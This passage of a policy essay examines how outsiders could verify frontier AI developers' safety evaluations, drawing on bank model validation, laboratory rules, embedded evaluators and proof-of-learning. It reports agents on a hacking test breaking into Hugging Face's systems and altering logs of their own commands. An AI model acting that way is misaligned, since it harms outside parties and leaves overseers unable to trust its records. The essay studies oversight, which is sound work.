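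The second team should be people who didn't build the test and whose manager isn't responsible for the release date. If they only rerun the evaluation, they may reproduce the memory crashes and get 20% again, so they should also read a random sample of the failed attempts. With ten crashes among 160 failures, a sample of 30 would include at least one crash about 88% of the time. The team could then search the remaining logs for the same fault.

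### Rules for banks and laboratories

In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the models banks use to set prices and estimate losses. They told banks to have each model validated by people who hadn't built or used it and had enough authority to get it changed. They also told banks to control and log changes to the code. Government examiners inspect the work. Guidance isn't legally binding, but the regulators can order a bank to correct unsafe practices and can fine it.

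Validation can still miss a simple bug. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives after adopting a new risk model that its model-review group had approved. The bank's task force later found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million over the losses.

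Banks can compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes, such as loan defaults and trading losses. AI developers lack this advantage because they can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether their safety evaluations were right.

Good Laboratory Practice is a closer match. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied these rules since 1979 to laboratory safety studies, such as animal tests, that companies submit to support new drugs. It wrote them after investigators found false results at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company. Each study needs a written protocol, a named director, and inspections by a quality assurance unit that is independent of the study. The laboratory archives the raw data, usually for two to five years, but doesn't have to publish it. FDA inspectors can examine the records, and the agency can reject a study or disqualify the laboratory.

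The threat works because a company can't sell a new drug without the FDA's approval. A frontier developer in the United States needs no such approval to release a model, so a regulator that rejected its evaluation could not stop the release without a new law. The rules also improve record-keeping more than study design. Myers and colleagues argued in 2009 that regulators had relied on studies of the chemical bisphenol A that followed Good Laboratory Practice but used insensitive methods. Similarly, a perfectly documented AI evaluation could miss a model's capabilities if its harness was weak.

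### What investigators could reconstruct at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine its records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is rare evidence of how well a developer's records support an outside check. The researchers say they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used.

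OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It supplied the broader set of 1,196 only on the third visit. The investigators couldn't repeat some of their earlier experiments on the broader set, so parts of the report rest on the smaller one.

The records also lacked several items in the minimum standard. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these within the time and computing available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. The investigators could establish much of what the agents had done, but they couldn't query the main model involved to see what it would do in similar situations, because OpenAI had deactivated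 and encrypted it after the incident. According to The Decoder, METR considers the ability to run such tests necessary for a thorough investigation.

Some of the logs were unreliable because the agents had tampered with them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, some recorded commands differed from those the agent had run. The agents' changes were small experiments and easy to spot, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out more successful tampering. A developer that tests capable agents therefore needs to store its logs where the agents can't alter them.

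The investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credit, mostly to have AI agents read transcripts that people had no time to read. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, containing errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. So people may not find the fault even when they have complete logs.

### Evaluators inside the company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes a broader form of inspection in which outsiders with secure access to unpublished information verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices against standards. Its four assurance levels range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that could withstand a developer's attempts to deceive the auditors.

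Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. Such evaluators can examine a model long before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development.

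Anthropic announced its terms in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares four of these arrangements, using details from the companies, news reports and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

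| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, with staff encouraged to talk freely | No prior approval; redactions only in limited categories, which METR may discuss |
| Apollo at OpenAI, six people for four months | Relevant code, data and intermediate checkpoints for agreed claims; staff whom OpenAI authorises | Own conclusions; OpenAI may have evidence removed, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
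| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Selected models, alignment evaluations and their results, and researchers who can explain them | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

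Of the four assignments, Transluce's is the closest to a check on evaluation code, because Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests. As announced, none of the assignments is to reproduce a published safety score. thezvi says that none of them involves checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, either.

Critics say OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. In October, METR had proposed access closer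 to an employee's. In a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), it said that outside experimenters would ideally have comparable access to the codebase and infrastructure, including training code.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thinks they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. That makes record-keeping rules more valuable, because even with generous access, a small team can check a few results thoroughly only if the company has kept the records the team needs.

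Outside readers may still be unable to check the evaluators' work. In November, METR reported from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), acknowledged that heavy redactions made the work harder for others to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. His reasons are plausible, but without those details readers have to trust METR as well as Anthropic.

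### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who can explain the code. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, OpenAI said on 1 October 2026 that it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, including in work with an outside evaluation organisation.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual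 property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that the company encourages such debate.

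Public evidence doesn't show who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers shared or which procedure they broke. Either way, employees may now be reluctant to help evaluators. Written rules on what employees may discuss would protect both staff and trade secrets. OpenAI's list of authorised employees provides some clarity but also lets the company choose who speaks. Anthropic instead encourages staff to share information with METR much as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

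### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic funds Accenture's embedded evaluators directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term, according to CNBC (2026).

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted credits worth far more than most nonprofits could easily spend in six days. It has also acknowledged, NPR reported, that its need for access to unreleased models encourages "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Wijk and colleagues say they were aware while drafting and editing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions. Goodfire may have closer financial ties to OpenAI, which reportedly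 considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. It suggests that each developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. Because the fund would choose the assessors, a company could not drop one that criticised it. The company could still refuse access, so the plan works best alongside a legal right of entry. Governments could also license the evaluators, and CNBC reports that California's governor signed two bills on such organisations and AI auditors in September 2026.

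### Rerunning parts of a training run

An inspector might also want to verify how the company trained the model. Repeating an entire frontier training run would cost too much, but Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the data and settings it used between them. The inspector picks some intervals, repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint and compares the result with the later one. A close match suggests that the recorded data and settings produced the model.

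Suppose a developer divides its training into 1,000 equal intervals and falsifies the records for ten of them. An inspector who reruns 50 randomly chosen intervals would use 5% of the original computing power and have about a 40% chance of picking at least one falsified interval. This method could have helped the referees who asked whether DeepSeek had trained DeepSeek-R1's base model on OpenAI's outputs.

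The two results rarely match exactly because of rounding differences, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Other researchers have found ways to forge the records. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed tests that caught all the forgeries known at the time, but new ones may get through. Reinforcement learning is harder to verify, because the model generates much of its own training data by acting in an environment and may act differently the second time. The inspector could use saved transcripts but would then have to trust them. A rerun would also repeat errors such as the one in Anthropic's reward program.

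### Developers' objections

The most serious objection is the risk of theft. A complete archive would put the weights, perhaps including versions of the model without safeguards, in one place with the harness and prompts. The minimum standard doesn't require a company to send copies to anyone, and inspectors can work on its premises, as METR did. But keeping dangerous old models for years still adds some risk. A company could reduce it by encrypting the models and storing them offline, with a procedure for restoring them. OpenAI encrypted the model from the Hugging Face incident but had no such procedure for the investigators, so they couldn't use it.

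Companies may also object that a second run would delay releases. Long tests would cause a real delay, especially if the rerun revealed a fault. However, the second team could start as soon as the first run finished, while other release work continued, and the rule would cover only results that support a safety claim. A company without time to repeat such a test probably also lacks time to respond to a bad result.

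Research code can change many times a day, so an annual validation like a bank's would soon be out of date. This is a good objection to certifying the whole codebase, but not to saving the version that produced a particular score. That version is easiest to save when the score is produced and may be impossible to recover a month later.

Finally, companies could treat the standard as paperwork, just as authors can tick "yes" on a conference checklist. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. An inspector could combine expertise with repeatable tests by choosing a few published scores at random, asking the company to reproduce them within a week and reading a sample of the logs. A developer that expects such a request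 has a reason to keep records good enough to reproduce its scores.
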